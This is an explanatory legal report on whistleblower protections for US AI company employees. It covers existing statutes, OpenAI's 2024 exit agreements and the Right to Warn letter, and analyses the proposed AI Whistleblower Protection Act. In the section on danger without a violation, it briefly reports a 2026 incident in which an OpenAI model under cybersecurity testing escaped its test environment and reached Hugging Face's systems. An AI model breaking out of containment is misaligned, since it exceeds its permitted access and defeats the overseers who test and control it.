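# Whistleblower protections for AI company employees in US legislation

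## What US law protects today, and how AI workers came to ask for more

Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports such a problem to someone able to act on it. Retaliation is an employer's punishment for that report, such as firing, demotion, threats or a warning to the worker's next employer. The United States has many whistleblower laws, but Congress wrote none of them for companies that develop artificial intelligence, and most protect only workers who report a suspected breach of law. Much of what AI researchers have warned about may break no law, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon, or security too weak to keep out a foreign spy.

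Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew public attention to gaps in whistleblower protections in 2024. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), which would protect employees who warn of serious danger as well as those who report violations. Later that year California adopted its own protections in SB 53, its law on the most capable AI models. How much either measure adds depends on the protections workers already had.

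### Exceptions to at-will employment

Employment in almost every American state is at will, meaning that unless a contract or statute provides otherwise, an employer may fire a worker at any time and for any reason, including for raising an unwelcome concern. Courts have made some exceptions. In California, according to CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for employers, firing someone for reporting certain violations would probably be wrongful termination even without a whistleblower statute.

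Congress has added its own exceptions piecemeal, often after an accident or a scandal. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces them from nuclear energy in 1978 to federal employees in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) also includes protections for truckers, merchant seamen, Olympic athletes and people who report asbestos in schools. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, enforces the anti-retaliation rules in more than 20 federal laws, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection*.

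These laws set different deadlines. A nuclear worker has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Secretary of Labor, while a worker who relies on the Toxic Substances Control Act has 30. Each statute also specifies what a report can be about and who can receive it. A report that meets all of a statute's conditions is a protected disclosure, but the same report sent to the wrong office may not be protected. According to OSHA, protected activity generally includes reporting conduct that the employee reasonably believes violates a relevant federal law. A concern that was reasonable on the facts known at the time therefore keeps its protection even if it later proves mistaken.

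The procedure is fairly generous to workers covered by one of these statutes. Under the nuclear law, the employee must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the firing, but not that it was the main reason. The employer is then liable unless it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. If the Secretary of Labor reaches no final decision within a year, the employee may take the case to federal court. Several later statutes follow the same pattern with shorter waits.

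### Securities law

The federal laws that come closest to covering an AI company's staff concern investors. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. Its whistleblower section, which OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* reproduces, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. They may report to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate. A worker who wins a retaliation case gets the job back with seniority intact, back pay with interest, and compensation for special damages, including legal costs. The company cannot make staff waive these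 rights or enforce a pre-dispute arbitration agreement, which would send the case to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections apply to employees of companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it, and of subsidiaries in those companies' consolidated accounts. They therefore cover Google DeepMind's staff, because its parent, Alphabet, is listed. They mostly did not cover employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when both companies were privately held. The Supreme Court has read the statute to cover employees of a listed company's private contractors as well, but lower courts have kept that extension fairly narrow. If an AI laboratory listed on the stock market, the Act would cover its staff without any new legislation, but it would not protect an engineer who reported that a model could help a terrorist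 unless the company had also deceived its shareholders.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, offers stronger remedies than Sarbanes-Oxley but to fewer people. An employee can sue in federal court without going to the Labor Department first and can recover double back pay. The default time limit is six years, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018). Somers had told senior managers at Digital Realty about suspected securities violations but had not told the SEC. He argued that Dodd-Frank protected him because it refers to disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains that the justices unanimously rejected his argument because the Act defines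 a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC.

That result matters for people who raise a concern at work first, as most apparently do. SEC data before the Court showed that about 80 per cent of those who received whistleblower awards in 2016 had reported internally before going to the agency. Dodd-Frank did not protect them until they went to the SEC. But the Act's definition of a whistleblower covers "any individual" and does not require a listed employer. The rules against securities fraud also apply when private companies sell shares, so an employee of a private laboratory who believed that it had lied to investors about its safety testing could report this to the SEC and claim Dodd-Frank's protection. The Act also created awards for people whose original information leads to successful enforcement, and the SEC (2011) adopted rules for the programme.

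One of those rules, Rule 21F-17, deals with contracts that employers use to keep workers silent. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a worker to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential. eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, which contains the rule's text, provides that "no person may take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a communication breaks the rule. It exempts only agreements about information from the legal representation of a client.

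The phrase "no person" gives the rule an unusual reach. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls it "outrageously broad" and questions whether the agency had the power to adopt it. The SEC has nonetheless actively enforced the rule since 2015, concentrating on separation agreements and similar employee documents, according to *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17*, a review of settled cases. It brought the first case, against the engineering contractor KBR, over the wording alone, and knew of no employee whom that wording had actually stopped from reporting. In 2023 the agency brought a case against Monolith Resources, a privately held company whose separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The rule therefore applies to privately held AI companies too, but it protects only communication with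 the SEC about possible securities violations.

### Trade secrets and state law

Evidence that a model is dangerous will often include information the company considers a trade secret, such as test results, training methods or descriptions of security weaknesses. Under federal law, stealing trade secrets is punishable by up to ten years in prison if the taker intends to benefit someone other than the owner, and the owner can also sue. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity under all federal and state trade secret laws when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A separate provision covers court filings made under seal.

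The immunity protects any individual, including contractors and former employees. It is a defence against lawsuits and prosecution, but it does not stop an employer from firing anyone. It also applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover a researcher who gives confidential test results to an official because the results are alarming, without suspecting any violation.

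State law is broader in one respect, since it does not depend on industry. Many AI laboratories have their main offices in California, where Labor Code section 1102.5 covers both private and public employers. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The employee may report to a public authority such as a regulator or the police, to a manager, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. An employer may not adopt a policy that prevents such disclosures, nor punish an employee for having made them in a previous job. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee.

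Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information, an exception that matters more for AI than for most industries. An engineer who sends confidential test results to a state official may have federal immunity from a trade secret claim, but the employer could still argue that California's ban on retaliation does not apply. It is hard to predict how a court would reconcile the two laws, so an employee has to decide whether to send the results without knowing if California law would protect them.

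New York went further when it amended section 740 of its Labor Law. An earlier version, which Justia still carries, protected workers only if they reported health care fraud or an actual violation that created a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022), the present text, protects employees who disclose something they reasonably believe is illegal or something they reasonably believe poses such a danger, without requiring an actual violation. It also covers former employees and individual independent contractors. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes Congress, courts, regulators and police.

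Under the New York law, a worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem before going to a public body. This does not apply if the danger is imminent and serious, if evidence is likely to be destroyed, or if the supervisor already knows and will not act. A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury, and a court may award punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully. This is probably the best of the general laws available to AI employees, but it is a state law and offers little to an engineer who lives and works in San Francisco.

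### Danger without a violation

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, illustrate the gap in whistleblower protection with an incident from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee, because the warning would have concerned something that had not yet happened, in a test that the company was free to run.

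It is unclear how far current law protects AI workers who report dangers, though advocates often claim that they have no protection at all. A good lawyer can sometimes show that a dangerous practice also involves a legal violation. For example, if a company tells customers that it tests every model for a certain risk but skips the test, the false statement may be unlawful even though the risk is not. Laws that require AI companies to publish and follow safety plans give employees more possible violations to report. But the employee must first find the violation, usually without being able to show the documents to many people, and bears the consequences if a court later disagrees. A company can break its own safety procedures without breaking a law, and Luskin argues that protection should extend to reports of such breaches. She gives the example of OpenAI staff who told the press that the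 company had rushed its testing of GPT-4o in 2024.

Federal law already contains a standard that would suit AI workers, which protects disclosures of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Federal employees who suffer retaliation for such disclosures may go to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. The 2009 economic stimulus act used almost the same words to protect employees of organisations that received its money, provided the danger related to the use of the funds. A permanent statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, extends the standard to employees of federal contractors and grantees. It may well cover some staff at AI companies that sell to the government, although whether it covers dangers unrelated to the contract is less certain. Truckers and seamen have a related right. A driver who reasonably fears that a vehicle's condition will seriously injure the driver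 or the public may refuse to operate it if the employer has declined to correct the condition, even if the condition breaches no regulation.

Protecting warnings about lawful dangers is an old idea, and Congress has applied it to private employers where public money or a familiar physical hazard was involved. The statute for nuclear workers, which advocates often cite as the model for AI, centres instead on legal violations. It serves those workers reasonably well because nuclear regulation is so dense that a serious hazard at a plant very likely breaches some rule. AI developers work under far fewer rules, so the same wording would protect their employees much less.

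Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and the California and New York statutes do not protect workers who go to a newspaper or speak to the public. Together, they cover only reports to agencies, legislators, courts and people inside the company. Congress has occasionally gone further, as in one of the school asbestos laws, which protects employees who bring a problem to public attention. AI workers have no equivalent protection, and the disputes of 2024 were largely about speaking publicly.

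### OpenAI's exit agreements

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

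The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He conceded that its exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, called the provision a mistake, and said he had not known about it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had made the promise. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

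Neither side disputes that the agreements existed and put vested equity at risk. Nobody has shown that OpenAI ever carried out the threat, and the only account of what Altman knew is his own. Existing law played very little part in the outcome. Kokotajlo had not reported a violation to anyone, so the anti-retaliation statutes did not apply. Rule 21F-17 would have protected a conversation with the SEC, but he wanted the freedom to criticise OpenAI in public. The company changed course because of press coverage, and a less newsworthy employer with the same agreements might have kept them.

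Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is harder to judge. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 from the team that worked on controlling future, more capable systems. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo describing the company's security as badly inadequate against theft by foreign actors, and that he had shared it with members of the board after a security incident. He said that the personnel department gave him a formal warning over the memo, and that when he was fired he heard that the memo was a major reason. The company's stated reason was a leak. He said this referred to a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material. OpenAI replied that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its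 work.

No public finding settles which account is right. Even if Aschenbrenner's is correct in every detail, he would have had a difficult claim under California's section 1102.5, because weak security against espionage does not obviously violate any statute or regulation. The disagreement about motive is a separate obstacle that a new statute would not remove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The "contributing factor" test could decide cases like these, because the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the test applies only if the employee has made a protected disclosure.

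### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems but only weak obligations to share it with governments, and that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

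The signatories addressed their four requests to the companies and did not propose a statute:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and should not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
- They should set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise those concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
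- They should support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with those bodies and with the public so long as they protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by members of its board. The last and boldest of the four requests would have allowed employees to publish confidential material as a final resort if they judged that the other channels had not worked. That is much more than the securities laws or the California and New York statutes protect. A company could reasonably object that this commitment would let its most alarmed employee decide whether to publish its secrets. The signatories answered that it would apply only until an adequate process existed, so a company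 could largely avoid the problem by creating one.

A month later, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company was using restrictive agreements to silence potential whistleblowers, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Prompting Congress to Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* recounts. Their letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, reached Grassley's office. According to Luskin, they alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC and required staff to keep violations confidential, get the company's approval before making disclosures to federal authorities, and give up whistleblower compensation.

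If the description of the documents is accurate, the allegations are legally strong. The terms closely resemble ones the SEC had already penalised elsewhere under Rule 21F-17, and the complainants did not need to show that OpenAI had stopped or punished anyone. But these are still allegations. OpenAI says it has since corrected its agreements, which suggests that some of the wording needed correction but is not an admission that it broke the rule. Although these employees worked in AI and many of their colleagues were worried about public safety, the federal rule that best fitted their complaint was one for protecting investors.

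Senator Chuck Grassley has said that AI whistleblowers also came to him directly. In remarks his office published after he introduced his bill, he criticised nondisclosure terms that keep people from reporting wrongdoing to Congress. He added that the bill was not meant to overturn nondisclosure agreements in general or end companies' rights to confidentiality.

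## The case for a stand-alone federal law: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a short bill that would forbid employers from punishing people for reporting certain dangers and legal violations involving AI. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri, and three Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Brian Schatz of Hawaii. It contains no safety rules, such as requirements to test models, publish plans or report incidents, so Congress could pass it without first agreeing on how to regulate AI.

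Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Ted Lieu (D-California) introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has the same operative wording as the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), so workers would have the same rights under either. Neither bill has become law.

### The sponsors' reasons

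The sponsors mainly argue that AI companies know far more about the dangers of their products than anyone who might oversee them. Coons said in his office's press release, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), that he had long been concerned about this gap between technology companies and regulators, independent researchers and the public. He called the bill one critical tool among others. Grassley argues that Congress can keep pace with a fast-moving industry only if the people who work in it are free to talk.

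Both senators' offices also say that restrictive severance agreements and NDAs discourage current and former employees from going to the federal government, including Congress. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, mentions the letter he sent Sam Altman the year before about OpenAI's allegedly illegal NDAs. Obernolte gave a different reason, saying that protecting people who report AI security vulnerabilities was "a matter of national security" and not only of fairness at work.

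The endorsers mostly repeated these points but added a few of their own. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the engineers and researchers closest to AI systems are the first to spot dangerous vulnerabilities. Jacklyn DeMar of The Anti-Fraud Coalition wanted insiders to be able to protect investors as well as the public. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, said the bill would let people report genuine dangers "without giving up their careers".

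Coons's argument is persuasive within its limits, because an outsider usually cannot examine an unreleased model, or the security around it, unless the company agrees. Gandhi makes a stronger claim, about who notices problems first, but neither press release gives an example. The complaint about contracts is documented, since OpenAI's exit agreements existed and the company changed them. But a ban on retaliation deals with contracts only indirectly, and the bill's provisions on agreements are narrower than the sponsors' remarks might suggest.

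Twenty-two organisations later signed a letter supporting the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They include the Center for Democracy & Technology, Public Knowledge, the National Consumers League and the National Employment Law Project, so the coalition extends well beyond groups that work on AI safety. No AI developer signed the letter or was among the six organisations that first endorsed the bill.

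### Workers and employers

The bill protects a "covered individual", a term that includes employees and independent contractors, both current and former. Secondary accounts disagree about whether contractors are covered, but the text clearly covers them, because it forbids retaliation in the terms of a contractor's work as well as in the terms of employment.

The bill defines an employer broadly, as any person or company that engages in commerce and pays a covered individual for work. It sets no threshold for revenue, number of staff or computing power, and the employer does not have to develop AI. A nurse who reports that her hospital's diagnostic software is endangering patients could qualify for protection, as could a bank employee who reports that a lending model breaks federal discrimination law. A worker would not have to prove that her employer is a frontier developer, meaning one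 that trains the most capable models. The bill would therefore reach a large part of the economy beyond AI laboratories.

The bill protects only people who are paid, which excludes an unpaid researcher who tests a company's model. Its protection is less clear for an employee of an outside evaluation firm. The bill bars the firm from retaliating against her because the firm pays her, but the AI developer pays only the firm. If the developer asked the firm to take her off the project because she had written to a senator, she could argue that the ban covers retaliation done "directly or indirectly", but the developer would reply that it had never been her employer.

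The bill prohibits retaliation by discharge, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting, harassment or any other discrimination. The list closely resembles the one in Sarbanes-Oxley but adds blacklisting and discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". The post-employment wording helps former employees who still hold company shares. If a developer cancelled a former engineer's equity because she had testified to Congress, she would have a claim. Kokotajlo probably would not have had one in 2024, because he had made no report to anyone the bill lists.

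### AI violations and security vulnerabilities

A worker may report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is any violation of federal law, including rules and regulations, that relates to or happens during the development, deployment or use of AI. The term also covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

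The word "violation" is slightly misleading for the second branch, since the bill only makes it illegal to punish someone for reporting a bad response to a danger, not to respond badly in the first place. This is how the sponsors deal with a field that has few rules. An engineer could safely complain that her company was about to release a dangerous model without first finding a regulation it had broken.

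The first branch covers only federal law, so a report that a company had broken California's SB 53 or ignored its own published safety policy would have to qualify under the second branch or under state law. Such a policy could still be important evidence, because a company that had promised a certain response to a certain danger would struggle to argue that doing nothing was appropriate. The bill does not define "appropriately", and few regulations offer courts a standard, so judges might rely heavily on what companies have promised.

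The second branch also concerns a failure to respond to a danger, not the danger alone, which creates a difficulty for the first person to notice a problem. Suppose an engineer finds that a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen, tells her manager that afternoon, and the company fires her the next day. When she spoke, the company had not yet failed to respond. A sympathetic judge could treat her warning as information "regarding" a violation, or decide that she reasonably expected the company to do nothing. A stricter judge might hold that she had spoken too early. Oddly for a safety law, she would be in a stronger position if she had warned the company once, seen no action and then warned it again.

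An AI security vulnerability is any security failure or lapse that "could potentially" allow someone to acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or other means. A worker who reports one does not have to show a danger to the public or a failure to respond. The word "emerging" limits the provision to systems whose performance, complexity or autonomy matches or exceeds what people generally consider state of the art when the vulnerability exists. A lapse that exposed a model that was several years old probably would not count.

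This provision fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal better than anything in existing law. Under the bill, he would not have needed to link the weak security his memo described to a statute or regulation. The provision does not fit a model that escapes by itself, as in the Hugging Face incident, where the problem was not a person acquiring OpenAI's model. An employee who had foreseen that incident would have had to rely on the wording about substantial and specific danger, or identify a federal law that the escape would break.

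Grassley's office says that the bill merges existing laws on AI and on whistleblowers. The bill's definition of AI, for example, has five alternative descriptions that closely follow a definition Congress adopted in its defence policy act for 2019. A separate definition of "artificial system" excludes any common commercial product within which AI is embedded, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". That phrase comes from a 2022 law on how federal agencies use AI, where it spared officials from listing every copy of an office program. It fits less well in a whistleblower law, because software companies now build very capable models into word processors. A worker who reported a danger in such a product should not have to argue that the bill's definition of AI covers it, though she would have a good argument, because one of the five alternatives, a "set of techniques" that includes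 machine learning, does not depend on the term "artificial system".

### Substantial and specific danger

Congress first used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, to protect federal employees who disclosed a danger to public health or safety. The Senate committee that reported the law explained that it would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who said that a particular reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained in general terms that the agency was not protecting the environment.

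The leading case is that of Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police. She told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and roads in the capital less safe, and the Interior Department later fired her. In 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals by federal whistleblowers, set out three considerations for deciding whether a danger was substantial and specific:

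- How likely the harm is. A disclosure earns no protection if the harm could come about only under speculative or improbable conditions.
- How soon it may happen. Harm in the near future points to a specific danger much more than harm in the distant future.
- How bad it would be. The severity of the consequences bears on whether the danger is substantial.

Chambers won on this point when the case returned to the court in 2010. Her claim that fewer officers were patrolling a named parkway and that accidents there had increased was concrete enough. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides such cases before they reach the court, has refused to protect warnings of remote or ill-defined dangers that involve no particular person, place or thing. New York's highest court took a similarly literal view of the same phrase in that state's law. It held in 1990 that fraudulent billing did not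 qualify because the harm was financial and not a danger to public health or safety.

Under these decisions, a researcher would probably have a strong case if she reported that a named model helped testers plan an attack on a power grid, that the safeguard against this failed in most trials, and that the company will release the model next month. She can identify the system, the harm and the date. A colleague who reported that the company is rushing to build machines that nobody will be able to control would probably have a weak case, even if he is right, because his warning resembles the general complaint about the environment in the Senate committee's example.

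Many AI researchers worry most about a small chance of an enormous harm at an uncertain date. A danger has to be both substantial and specific, and the Federal Circuit counts severity towards the first requirement but probability and timing towards the second. A terrible outcome therefore may not make up for a low probability. If an engineer put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred over five years, a judge could call it improbable and distant, even though no regulator would accept that risk in a nuclear plant. The engineer would do better to report the concrete failure that led to her estimate, such as a monitoring system that does not work, than the estimate itself.

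Three features of S. 1792 might make courts somewhat more generous to whistleblowers. The bill adds national security to the traditional categories of public health and safety, which should help workers who warn about espionage or military use. It refers to a danger that AI "may pose", a looser phrase than the one in the 1978 law. And the worker needs only a reasonable belief. In cases under the federal employees' law, judges ask whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion. An observer with technical training might take seriously a risk that a layperson would find far-fetched.

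The decisions about federal employees would not bind the courts that heard AI cases. Complaints under S. 1792 would go through the Labor Department and then to regional federal courts, which for most workers in California means the Ninth Circuit. Those courts would probably start with the existing decisions because the bill's wording is nearly the same.

### Reasonable belief

The bill protects a worker who provides information about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation or an AI security vulnerability. Luskin correctly notes that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone broke a law. She describes the standard as good faith, but the bill's wording is a little stricter. Courts interpreting the same words in Sarbanes-Oxley generally require both that the worker sincerely held the belief and that a reasonable person with the same training and knowledge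 could have held it.

To be protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law, a worker must reasonably believe both that the danger is substantial and specific and that the company responded to it inappropriately. The second belief may be harder to justify for someone who sees only part of the company's work. A junior engineer might know that a test went badly but not that another team had already fixed the problem. Her report should still qualify if her conclusion was reasonable given what she knew, even if the company could later show that it had responded well.

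### Recipients of a report

A worker may report outside the company to the appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. She may also report to her supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act on the problem. The bill separately protects people who start, testify in or assist an investigation or proceeding by an agency, the Justice Department or Congress.

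A worker can choose freely among these recipients. Unlike New York's section 740, the bill does not normally require her to tell a supervisor before going to the authorities. It also protects a report made only inside the company, whereas Somers lost under Dodd-Frank because he had reported only internally. This is probably one of the bill's most valuable provisions, since most people seem to raise a concern at work first.

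Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to a "Federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency. S. 1792 omits the word "Federal", so a worker could reasonably argue that it also covers reports to a state regulator or the local police. It is less certain that the bill covers reports to every useful federal office. The United States has no general AI regulator, and a government laboratory that tests models but neither makes nor enforces rules may not be a "regulatory or law enforcement agency". A cautious employee who wanted to warn such a laboratory might do better to write to a member of Congress, because the bill lists members of Congress without any such qualification.

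It is also unclear whether the bill covers disclosures to the board of directors. A director certainly has authority to act, but an outside director may not be "working for" the company in the ordinary sense. This could matter in practice, because Aschenbrenner shared his memo with board members. The bill would not protect his stated offence at OpenAI, sending a document to three outside researchers, because it does not list private experts as recipients.

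The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, including on social media. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has proposed protecting them when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The bill is narrower here than the civil service law that supplied its central phrase. Chambers won her job back after speaking to a newspaper, and a federal employee may generally do so unless a statute prohibits the disclosure or the information is secret for reasons of defence or foreign affairs. S. 1792 would not protect an AI engineer who made the same kind of disclosure to a newspaper. The restriction is a clear choice in favour of confidentiality, and the bill does not grant the boldest request in the Right to Warn letter.

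The report must also be a "lawful act". Sarbanes-Oxley has the same condition, but it could cause more trouble here because evidence about AI often includes trade secrets. S. 1792 does not extend the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to reports of dangers that break no law. A researcher who described an alarming test to a senator's staff would be fairly safe. If she handed over the company's test data, her employer could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected.

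### From the Labor Department to court

A worker who suffers retaliation must first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The bill applies the complaint procedure in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the United States Code, part of an aviation safety law of April 2000. The Labor Department already has detailed rules for that law, published in the eCFR, that cover hearings before administrative law judges, review after the hearing, and settlements. Using this procedure means Congress doesn't have to design a new system and lawyers can draw on a quarter of a century of decisions.

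S. 1792 borrows the aviation law's procedure for complaints to the Labor Department and sets no filing deadline of its own, so the aviation law's short deadline of 90 days from the retaliation applies. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows the same procedure but sets its own deadline of 180 days. Some summaries of the bill give six years for filing a complaint, but that period applies to the later lawsuit in federal court.

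A worker may bring that lawsuit in federal district court only if she has first filed a complaint with the Labor Department, the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the filing, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith. An engineer who waited a year to consult a lawyer, believing that she had six years to act, would probably be unable to pursue either the complaint or the lawsuit. She would have missed the department's deadline, and she could not sue without first filing a complaint there.

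The bill's time limits for lawsuits are confusing. The text bars a lawsuit brought more than six years after the retaliation, "or" more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the relevant facts. It also bars any lawsuit after ten years. Read literally, the text applies whichever limit comes first, so almost everyone who is openly fired would have three years to sue. But then no one could sue after six years, and the ten-year limit would have no effect. The drafters may have meant the three-year rule as an extension for people who discover the facts late, but a careful lawyer would assume that the limit is three years. Dodd-Frank, whose wording the bill closely follows, has the same ambiguity.

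The aviation procedure favours the worker on proof. As OSHA (2003) describes it, the Secretary gives the employer 60 days from receipt of the complaint to respond and meet the investigator. The burdens of proof are the same as under the nuclear law, and the investigation may go ahead only if the worker has made an initial showing on the "contributing factor" test and the employer has not already met its own burden. If the Secretary then finds reasonable cause to believe retaliation took place, the aviation law provides for a preliminary order to give the worker her job back, and the employer's objections do not suspend that order.

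The bill may have a flaw in how it applies these tests. It attaches the aviation law's burdens of proof to complaints filed with the Labor Department, but its paragraph on lawsuits in district court covers only jury trials and time limits. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies the burdens to lawsuits too, and the Supreme Court relied on them in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) when it held that a whistleblower need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. An employer sued under S. 1792 could argue that the ordinary, stricter test of causation applies in court. The worker would answer that Congress would not have wanted her case to become harder just because the Labor Department was slow. She might well win that argument, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence that applies the burdens to lawsuits.

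Either side may demand a jury trial. That would probably help many workers, since a jury may be more sympathetic than a judge to an engineer who warned about a danger, but it also makes a case longer and more expensive.

### What a successful worker would receive

Under S. 1792, a worker who wins would be entitled to her job back with the seniority she would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include litigation costs, expert witness fees and reasonable attorneys' fees. The Secretary of Labor or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. Dodd-Frank also doubles back pay, but only in court. S. 1792 would require the Labor Department to double it too, so a worker could get double back pay without suing.

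Suppose an employer fires an engineer who earns $300,000 a year, or $25,000 a month, for reporting a security lapse to a Senate committee. If she wins her case after eight months out of work, her lost pay is 8 × $25,000 = $200,000. Sarbanes-Oxley would give her that amount plus interest, if it covered her report at all. S. 1792 would give her double, or $400,000, plus interest. One year of simple interest at an illustrative 6 per cent would add $24,000 on the doubled sum, or $12,000 if a court calculated it on the original loss.

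Earnings from other work would change the result. Courts usually subtract what a worker earned in the meantime, and the bill doubles the back pay "otherwise owed", which suggests that the subtraction comes first. If the engineer had made $40,000 from consulting during the eight months, her loss would be $160,000 and her double back pay $320,000. If she instead earned nothing for eight months and then took a job paying $240,000 a year, she would still be losing $5,000 a month. If the final decision came a year after she started that job, her total loss would be $260,000 and her double back pay $520,000.

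The bill does not address whether unvested equity counts as back pay, though for many AI engineers the shares would be worth more than the salary. Suppose shares worth $500,000 would have vested during her eight months without work. As back pay, they would double to $1 million and bring the award to $1.4 million before interest. As compensatory damages, they would add only $500,000, for a total of $900,000. A clear definition of back pay would prevent a dispute that is otherwise almost certain.

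If the engineer filed her complaint 60 days after her dismissal, the 180-day wait would end 240 days after she lost her job. She would go about eight months without pay before she could take her case to federal court, unless the Labor Department ordered her reinstatement first.

The bill offers no reward for information. The only payments it provides for are remedies for retaliation, although some accounts mention monetary awards, perhaps by analogy with the SEC's programme. A worker whose report prevented a disaster would receive nothing unless her employer retaliated against her. The bill also has no effective date and no clause that applies it to past events, so by the usual rules it would take effect on enactment and would not help people whom AI companies had already dismissed.

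### Waivers, secrecy and arbitration

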